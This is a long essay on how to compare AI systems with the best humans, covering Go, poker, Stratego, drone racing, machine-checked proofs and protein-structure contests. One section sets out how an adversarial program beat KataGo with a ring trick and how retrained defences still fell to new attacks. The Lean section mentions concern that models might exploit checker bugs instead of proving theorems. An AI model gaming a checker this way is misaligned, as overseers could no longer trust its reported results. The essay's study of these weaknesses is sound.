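The game designer Frank Lantz discussed the match with the Go teacher Nate Morse in an interview published the following month. Morse didn't really believe that Shin could nearly hold KataGo level when playing Black without komi, and called the idea absurd. He raised it because Shin had given back only 7 of his 18.5 points in the third game, and doing the same from an even start would produce that result. But a player who is far ahead can give up points for safety, for example two points to close off an area where something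 might go wrong, and Shin did this deliberately. In an even game he would have had no points to spare, and KataGo could have forced the kind of fight that lost him the first game.

KataGo also has a mode for handicap games, which Morse believed the organisers had left off. KataGo's developers created it by training the program in games where one side could examine many more continuations than the other. The side that searched more learnt aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to refute, even when a perfect opponent could refute them easily. Morse thought KataGo might have won the second game with this mode on. The sponsors reportedly want to hold a match every year and gradually strengthen KataGo's settings.

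Other two-stone games suggest that Shin did unusually well. Professionals regularly play online against FineArt, another leading program, with two stones and a minute per move, and Morse says that FineArt wins about 90% of those games. These games are casual, and the professionals have far less time to think than Shin did. Lee Sedol had two stones in two games of his farewell match against HanDol, winning the first and losing the second. The Korea Times (2021) reported that he also lost their game without a handicap.

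Morse also estimated how far KataGo is from perfect play. When it plays against itself, most errors seem to lose a fraction of a point, and the winner barely wins. He is fairly confident that a perfect player would beat it by less than one full stone, or about 14 points, and suspects that the gap is closer to seven. If that is right, and if two stones make Shin roughly KataGo's equal, then perfect play is at most about 32 points above the best human, and KataGo has covered at least 18 of them, more than half of the headroom. This calculation is rough because points gained against one opponent don't simply add to points gained against another. Self-play is also a poor way to find errors that both copies make, and KataGo did miss winning moves in Husna and Müller's puzzles.

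### What handicaps and ratings measure

A handicap in chess does not equal a fixed number of rating points, because its effect depends on how much time the players have. The chess engine Leela, playing without a rook, was about equal to a player rated 2,400 in slow games, but it outperformed grandmasters rated 2,700 in blitz. People with little time to think had more trouble using their extra rook.

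The form of the handicap also matters. *How much stronger can AI be?*, a discussion on a Go forum, distinguishes extra stones from "reverse komi", in which the weaker player receives points at the start. Points are worth the same to everyone, but extra stones help little if the player doesn't know how to attack with them. The percentage of even games that each side wins is a third measure, and the three can give different estimates of the gap between two players.

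As in Nine Men's Morris, perfect play alone may not be the best way to beat people at handicap Go. One contributor argued that a perfect player who gave a top professional five stones would calculate that a perfect opponent could not lose, and might therefore settle for a narrow defeat. The developers of the handicap versions of Leela and KataGo instead trained them to exploit errors that a perfect opponent would never make. Success in a handicap match is therefore evidence that a program can both find good moves and make its opponent's choices difficult.

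Ratings from even games mostly measure the first ability, but they become less useful as engines approach perfect play. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, then a nearly perfect engine can improve further and still draw with a careful rival. The Leela project expects its handicap versions to keep improving much faster than standard chess would allow. Handicap games are therefore a better measure of how far machines are above people, provided that reports of the results include the time limits and the engine's settings.

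### Poker and Stratego

In poker, luck can hide a large difference in skill. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) tested their program Libratus against four professionals who specialize in two-player Texas hold'em with no limit on bets. The match lasted 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017. The professionals shared $200,000 according to how well they did.

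The organisers removed much of the luck by dealing every hand twice. In one room a professional held one set of cards and Libratus the other, and in a second room Libratus played another professional with the sets swapped. A run of good cards therefore helped both sides equally. If both players bet everything before the last cards came, the organisers gave each the average result over all the cards that could have followed. Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand, and a result that good would have been very unlikely if the two sides had been equal.

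The professionals compared notes during the match and looked for weaknesses in Libratus. Overnight, the program computed better responses to the bet sizes they had used most, so the strategy they were studying kept changing. Because they had time to study it, the result is more convincing than a win over players new to the program.

Dealing hands twice is harder with six players. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) instead used a statistical correction for luck to evaluate their next program, Pluribus. Suppose two aces are worth two big blinds more than an average hand. If a player is dealt them and wins three big blinds, the correction subtracts two for the lucky deal and counts only one. It makes similar adjustments for later cards and for the program's own random choices. These adjustments average zero over all possible deals, so a wrong estimate of a hand's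 value makes the correction less effective but doesn't favour either side.

Pluribus played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals and won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. That standard error implies a typical swing of 0.025 × √10,000 = 2.5 big blinds per hand after the correction. With swings of five big blinds, as in the simpler limit game, the same precision would have taken 40,000 hands. Its average win was just under two standard errors above zero, so the evidence that Pluribus was better than the professionals is reasonably good, but less decisive than for Libratus.

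Stratego is a board game with far more hidden information than poker. Each player arranges 40 pieces of various ranks, hidden from the opponent, who learns a piece's rank only when it clashes with another. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the level of strong human players in 2022 but did not establish a lead over the very best. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a program that cost only a few thousand dollars to train. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful Stratego players in history, Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1.

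Ataraxos scored 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points over Niemeijer. Twenty games against one person were too few to measure that lead precisely, or for Niemeijer to study the program as thoroughly as the poker professionals studied Libratus. Nobody has solved Stratego, so the strength of perfect play is unknown.

### Drone racing

Rules also fix the winner of a race, but a racing machine has to cope with air, motors and imperfect cameras. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced their autonomous drone, Swift, against three human champions who steered by a live video feed. The developers trained Swift mainly in a simulator, with rewards for progress towards the next gate and penalties for crashing. They then used data from real flights to correct the simulator's errors.

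Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. It beat one champion 5–4, another 4–3 and the third 6–3, a small lead compared with those of the best game-playing programs. The conditions were also not quite equal. Swift had onboard motion sensors and reacted faster than any person can, but the pilots' video updated four times as often. The champions had a week to practise on the track, while Swift had trained specifically for it. A person would probably have adapted better if the lighting or the position of a gate had suddenly changed.

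In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single camera, beat three former champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. A knockout shows less precisely than a long series how far the drone was ahead. Average lap times and crash counts would be more informative, since a drone can have the fastest lap and still lose races by hitting gates.

### Programs that beat Go engines by odd play

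A program that learns from self-play trains mostly on positions that its own style of play produces, and it can be very weak in others. To find such weaknesses, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be far stronger than any person.

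The attacking program was poor at Go, and human amateurs could beat it easily. Its main trick was to build a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, then slowly enclose KataGo's ring of stones from outside. For some reason KataGo evaluated such rings as safe until it was too late. The trick was simple enough for a person to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it to beat a KataGo program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

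KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of these positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* The second defence trained attackers and defenders in repeated rounds, so that each new defender learnt from the latest attack. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. New attackers, trained against each defence, won 91% of games against the version of KataGo with the extra examples, 81% against the defender from the repeated rounds and 78% against the vision transformer. The defences often worked against attacks the programs had been trained on, but none withstood the new ones.

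In the interview with Lantz, Morse said that the original ring trick no longer works on KataGo and that Shin had not used anything like it. He believed that many other weaknesses exist, most of them harder for people to understand, but didn't think they mattered much because developers can train the program on each one once it is found. Developers can do that for a known weakness, but Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that fixing one can leave others open, at least in the versions they tested. Someone who relies on a program for more than a game may not control when an opponent finds the next weakness.

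These results also conflict with the idea of a single scale of strength. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and an amateur with the right trick has beaten KataGo. An Elo rating predicts results well only when players who beat strong opponents also tend to beat weak ones. A new rating for KataGo based on games against the attacking program would be far too low, and its usual rating doesn't show that such an opponent exists.

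KataGo is still superhuman against people who play ordinary good Go, including professionals, but the 2023 attack showed that people who knew the trick could beat it. A claim that a game-playing program is superhuman should therefore state whether its opponents had the chance to study it for weaknesses, as the poker professionals did with Libratus.

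## Proofs, programs and records that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is valid if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier theorems, and a computer can check whether it does. Unlike the result of a Go match, the validity of a proof doesn't depend on how good an opponent is. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, in one case since 1859, and computers have checked the most famous of these proofs step by step.

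### How a proof checker works

A *formal* proof includes every step, even those that a journal proof leaves to the reader. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer has to do the checking, because there are too many steps for a person.

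A simple example is the theorem that the square of an even number is even. A number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. Then n² = 4k² = 2(2k²), so n² is also twice a whole number. In a formal proof, the author has to supply the number 2k² and derive the equation n² = 2(2k²) from named laws of multiplication. If the author supplies k² by mistake, the equation doesn't follow and the checker rejects the proof.

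Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, treats a statement as a specification and a proof as an object that meets it. Authors can use commands that search for routine steps. Lean translates the result into elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* accepts or rejects each one. A wrong step should not get past the kernel, whether the proof came from a professor or from a language model that guessed a million times. The kernel's output is therefore also a convenient reward for training models.

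Authors rarely start from the axioms, because they can cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Even so, formalising a long proof used to be slow. Formalising Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof has 13 million lines.

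The kernel is software too, so it can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a bogus proof of the theorem because of a bug that Lean's developers have since fixed. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several checkers written by different programmers, who are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

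### What the checker leaves to people

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to such claims, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. Accidentally making the statement too easy would be worse, because the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

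An expert can check a two-line statement by reading it, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and the guide's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since an error in the definitions would presumably have made it false.

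A checker also doesn't show whether a theorem matters. It would apply the same rules to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as to a proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

### Open problems as the human baseline

A famous open problem provides a much stronger best-human baseline than researchers usually get by recruiting and paying people. Every specialist who cared about the problem had years to try it with any available tool, and solving it would have made their reputation. They all failed, so a machine that produces a valid proof beats the baseline, and it can't have memorised the answer from its training data.

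This baseline is only as strong as the attempts behind it, and perhaps nobody has spent more than an afternoon on an obscure open problem. The comparison also favors the machine, because people score zero on open problems by definition, and nobody counts the problems that people can solve and the machine can't.

First Proof, a trial that published its results in June 2026, instead gave humans the advantage. Its ten research problems were ones that mathematicians had recently solved but not yet published, so humans scored ten out of ten by design and a machine could at best tie. Anonymous experts graded the answers of four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three from university groups. Husain (2026) reports in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* that none of the four systems matched a top mathematician. They also made factual errors even when told to double-check their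 references. Two of the strongest candidates, Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, did not take part.

The trial fairly represented the systems it tested, but stronger ones appeared within months. OpenAI's results that autumn came from an internal model that it had started training only in late August. On FrontierMath, teams of mathematicians had jointly solved 35% of the problems in a few hours. Models reached 94% by September, according to a review of AI forecasts that the writer Benjamin Todd published in October. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

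### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The term (u·∇)u can concentrate motion in an ever smaller region, while viscosity spreads it out. For about 90 years nobody knew whether viscosity always prevents a smooth flow from "blowing up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

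OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found an answer. On 1 September it set AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Staff asked some groups to prove that a Navier–Stokes flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can blow up. They also assigned easier problems, including the Euler equations, which are the same equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that an Euler flow can blow up with no outside force.

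Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler proof and later passed the most useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the start, a group of some 10,000 agents had a proof. In their solution, a smooth outside force sets a still fluid moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks. Several terms in the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force needed to balance them stays smooth. GPT-6 Astra, a released model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

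The agents had human work to build on. Scientific American traces one approach to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on it for about a year with help from Anthropic's models, and by 15 August they had proved blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force. Rumours of their work prompted OpenAI's attempt. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the proof, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about the credit. Their dispute affects how much of the achievement belongs to the machines, but not whether the proof is correct.

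The prize rules allow an outside force, but a proof that uses one leaves open whether a fluid can blow up by itself. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can, also in a form a computer can check. Terence Tao discussed the proof on his blog that month.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Also on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. It concerns the zeta function,

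ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where this sum has no finite value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½, so that they lie on a single line.

The positions of the zeros limit how irregularly the primes can be spread. For example, there are about 2.2 quintillion primes below 10²⁰, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula estimates their number to within about 18 billion, an error of less than one part in 100 million.

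Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, although it improved a bound on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line. Soon afterwards, AI proved that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, a result Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only distances of ½ or more.

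Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude worked closely with a mathematician. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. They produced a Lean library of 17 million lines but no readable paper.

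Nobody could have refereed the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by hand, but the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified it within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes their checks. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted before any proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof.

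Sutherland (2026) describes some of these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. An author could cheat by adding the desired conclusion as an extra axiom, so Sutherland listed everything the main theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard axioms. The files of the underlying library matched the official ones byte for byte, which rules out a doctored definition. The code was compiled with Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the bug that Trail of Bits found, so the results from the separate checkers matter. One of them, written in Rust, checked the whole proof in under half an hour.

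### The October manuscripts and theoretical computer science

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026), which is far less effort than 10,000 agents working for days.

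About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the roughly 400 papers without it because of a sign error. That is a low rate, but hardly anyone had read the rest by then, so more errors may turn up. Lean code also doesn't guarantee that a paper's main result has been checked. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only one of the conjecture's corollaries, and OpenAI had not claimed that it proved more.

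The best-known result in the release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which came with a Lean certificate. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables and rules that each link two of them, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If every rule can hold at once, finding a solution is easy because you can choose a value for one variable and follow the rules from there. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly) to tell a puzzle in which nearly all the rules can hold together from one in which hardly any can.

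The conjecture sets limits on many other problems. One is splitting a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her reaction in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof introduces a completely new code, with a "crazy recursive construction" unlike those specialists had been using. Finding it therefore took more than a patient search through familiar methods.

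The same release contained a proof that L = BPL, which few experts had doubted. It means that access to random numbers gives no extra power to programs with very little memory. The answer to another question, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007 about building arbitrary quantum operations, was the opposite of what most specialists expected. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. Experts who graded these answers by whether they agreed with them would have marked some correct answers wrong.

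On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). They verified the proof and made it simpler and clearer.

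Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, on the same day. The *permanent* of an n×n table of numbers is a sum with one term for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. Both companies proved that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. Anthropic's lower bound was exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), and OpenAI's was slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known circuits need about 2ⁿ steps, vastly more than either bound, so there is still a lot of room for a stronger lower bound or a smaller circuit.

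### Constructions that beat a record

In some mathematical problems, the goal is to find an object that is as large, small or efficient as possible. Checking a new record can be much easier than finding one, and the improvement can be expressed as a number.

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices (square tables of numbers) in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven in 1969, and mathematicians later proved that six are not enough. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying out the algebra.

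The record applies only under certain conditions. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, although other researchers published a version without them within weeks. It also never swaps the order of two factors, so it works on blocks and can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. A 1970 method that does swap factors needs only 46 multiplications. An earlier DeepMind program reached 47 in 2022 for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

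For large n×n matrices, repeating Strassen's method takes a number of steps that grows like n^2.807, and repeating AlphaEvolve's reduces the exponent to 2.792. Mathematicians had long before reached an exponent of about 2.37 in theory, using other methods that are far too cumbersome to use in practice. One of OpenAI's October papers lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, by what Aaronson calls a completely different approach. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Nobody knows whether 2 is attainable, but if it is, the machine achieved about a third of the remaining possible improvement in one step.

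### Programs scored by hidden tests

Programming contests check programs by running them on inputs the contestants have not seen. This check is weaker than a proof, because a program can pass every test and still fail on another input, but it works for problems where nobody would write a formal proof.

At the September 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the main programming contest for university teams, the best human team solved 11 of 12 problems. Under the same five-hour limit, OpenAI's system solved all 12 and Google's solved 10. The AI systems competed in a separate track and had far more computing power than the human teams, each made up of three students sharing one computer. Because OpenAI's system reached the maximum score, the contest couldn't measure how far ahead it was.

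The AtCoder World Tour Finals include a contest without that limit. Contestants spend ten hours on one optimisation problem that is too hard to solve exactly, and their programs get more points for better solutions. In July 2025 Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer, won with a score nearly 10% above that of OpenAI's system, which finished second, ahead of the other human finalists.

EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes a scientific programming test from late 2026. In each of 100 tasks, an AI system had up to 12 hours to improve a working program, and hidden tests compared the result with an expert's solution to the same task. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61. Claude Opus 5.5 won by more than five points on 72 tasks.

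Each system tried each task only once, so the five-task difference between the top two could easily be luck. The lead over the experts is much too large to be luck, but it is only as impressive as the experts' effort, and a scientist may well stop improving a program once it is good enough for the research. A prize for beating the AI's score, with the same 12 hours and the same development data, would give a better baseline.

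### Correctness, importance and understanding

One of OpenAI's October papers speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation central to signal processing. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n data points, and nobody had broken that barrier since the 1960s. The new running time is roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999, and Aaronson adds "give or take some 9's". For a billion data points, the smaller exponent saves about one step in three trillion. The theorem has no practical use in signal processing, but it matters to people who want to know whether the barrier was real.

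Specialists also make distinctions among solved problems that a proof checker would not. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, was far more affected by a batch of problems that OpenAI solved in the summer of 2026 than by AI's earlier solutions to puzzles posed by Paul Erdős. The new batch included questions whose answers Yuen cared deeply about, and one that Yuen had spent years on as a graduate student. Mathematicians usually call a theorem important because of what it connects or makes possible, which can take decades to learn.

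A valid proof can also do little to explain why the theorem is true. Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without help from AI. Alpöge tried to produce a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis but gave up on a draft of more than 250,000 pages. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) quotes a description of the draft as an "unreadable travesty of slop".

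Some of this may be temporary. Hales notes that when the company Math Inc. formalised a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, its AI wrote about 500,000 lines, which later pruning cut to 200,000. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) mentions that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. But no program can check clarity the way a kernel checks a proof, and only readers can judge whether an explanation has helped them.

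Experts in formal proof have worried about this too. After the October release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcomed the idea of large-scale formalisation in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, but opposed calls to do it as quickly as possible. They wrote that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to change how they judge one another. The committee of STOC, one of their leading conferences, said in its 2027 rules that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It limited each author to five submissions and required a video in which an author explains the work. The conference still received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years. In November 2026 Fortnow described a hiring proposal from a group of faculty. Hiring committees would consider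 at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understands them.

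## Protein structures and weather: predictions scored against nature

Checking a proof requires only the proof and the axioms, but checking a claim about the shape of a molecule or next Tuesday's weather requires a measurement. In a *blind prediction*, forecasters submit their answers before anyone knows the right one, and researchers later compare those answers with the measurement. A machine can't have memorised an answer that nobody has yet, and a persuasive explanation doesn't help, because the score depends only on how far the prediction was from the result.

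Every published weather forecast is a blind prediction. Biologists had to organise a contest to get the same kind of test.

### The CASP contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the sequence of amino acids, but finding the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. They have therefore long wanted to compute the shape from the sequence.

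The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested protein structure predictions every two years since 1994. According to CASP (2026), the organisers ask laboratories which structures they are about to solve, and release only the sequences. Competitors typically have three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the parts they judge, then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. In 2024, more than 100 research groups submitted over 120,000 predictions for about 150 targets. The organisers choose challenging targets. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a randomly chosen, recently solved structure would on average be easier to predict than most of them.

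The main score for a single protein is the GDT_TS, and *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains how to compute it. A program lays the predicted chain over the real one and counts the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1 ångström of its true position. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about two-thirds of the length of a single bond between two carbon atoms.) It repeats the count for distances of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and averages the four percentages:

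GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a protein has 200 amino acids and a prediction places 150 of them within 1 ångström, 184 within 2, 194 within 4 and all 200 within 8, the percentages are 75, 92, 97 and 100, and the score is their average, 91. A loop of ten amino acids that points in the wrong direction lowers the score by at most five points, however far it is from its true position.

### AlphaFold 2 against expert groups

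DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 entered the 2020 contest, CASP14, and its median score was 92.4, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, which means most details were right. The next-best predictions for those targets scored below 60, which means only the overall shape was right. One assessor, Nick Grishin, said at a meeting during the contest that the group was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow".

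One target, a receptor from the cell membrane of a microbe, helped to settle that question, because nobody knew its structure when the groups made their predictions, so it could not have leaked. The biologists who had supplied the protein had been unable to interpret their X-ray data for years, and they used AlphaFold 2's prediction to finish the structure. AlphaFold 2 scored about 80 on this target, and the next-best groups scored about 55.

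CASP ranks groups by *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which a prediction beats the average entry. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold 2 an average of 2.65 and its closest competitor 1.00. A z-score depends on how well everyone else did, so an absolute measure is more useful here. The TM-score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and unlike GDT_TS it adjusts for the length of the protein. *Protein Structure Prediction* gives these averages for the 2020 targets:

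| Entry | Type | All 87 targets | 23 targets with no known relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Learned program | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| BAKER | Expert group | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| FEIG-R2 | Expert group | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Zhang-Server | Automatic server | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| BAKER-ROSETTASERVER | Automatic server | 0.64 | 0.38 |

Nobody can predict a protein's structure unaided, so the human baseline is experts using software. BAKER is David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, one of the most successful in the field. An expert group can run any program, read the literature and discard results that look wrong, while a server has to make its predictions automatically. The Baker laboratory's experts scored 0.10 higher than its server, which is a rough measure of what their judgement and extra time added. AlphaFold 2 scored 0.17 higher than the experts.

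This is close to the baseline that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, which is trained people with good tools. It is also a strong baseline, because laboratories had been competing for a quarter of a century and their reputations depended on the results. But DeepMind's staff were also experts using software, and *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* mentions that CASP classed their entry as a human group. The contest therefore compared teams, and the winning team left far more of the work to a trained neural network than its rivals did.

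### The limit set by experimental error

Even a perfect prediction would score below 100. Experimenters infer the positions of atoms from blurred data, a crystal can press a protein slightly out of its natural shape, and some loops are always moving. Two laboratories that solve the same structure will therefore get slightly different answers, and a median score of 92.4 is within the range of that disagreement. Above this level, a mismatch may come from an error in the experiment rather than in the prediction, and the contest's scoring can't distinguish the two.

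The best expert group in the table was 0.26 short of a perfect TM-score of 1. AlphaFold 2 closed 0.17 of that gap, or about 65%. It closed a larger share of the achievable gap, because the highest achievable score is somewhere below 1. On the 23 targets with no known relative, it closed 0.23 of a 0.39 gap, or 59%. After one contest, there was almost no measurable room left for improvement on ordinary single proteins.

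### Complexes, RNA and the 2026 contest

*CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in 2024 competitors did not miss the overall fold of any target. It describes the problem as nearly solved for *domains*, the compact units that make up larger proteins. The remaining errors were in irregular stretches and in parts that change shape when another chain binds to them.

Predictions have much more room to improve for molecules that work together. Predictions of protein complexes improved greatly in 2022, but CASP saw signs of a plateau in 2024. CASP describes immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to a virus, as a major failure area for current methods. AlphaFold and its relatives rely heavily on evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, and a program can find such pairs by comparing the same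 protein across thousands of species. An antibody and its target have not evolved together in this way, because the body makes the antibody within weeks of an infection. Predictions for small drug-like molecules are also difficult when nothing similar is on record.

The structure of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that cells use to carry and process genetic information, is even harder to predict. CASP found that in 2024 deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and that both did badly when there was no similar known structure to copy. *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* describes predictions of short local helices as reliable and those of assemblies of several RNA molecules as speculative. Some targets had much closer known relatives than others. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* lists one RNA whose closest known relative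 had a similarity of 0.89, and an assembly of six 744-unit chains whose closest relative had a similarity of only 0.33.

People still contributed to the best entries in these areas. Kagaya, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) report in *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16* that their group came first for protein complexes. They ran several AI models, ranked the results and then refined the predictions by hand using evidence from published research. It is hard to know how much the manual refinement added without a second entry that leaves it out.

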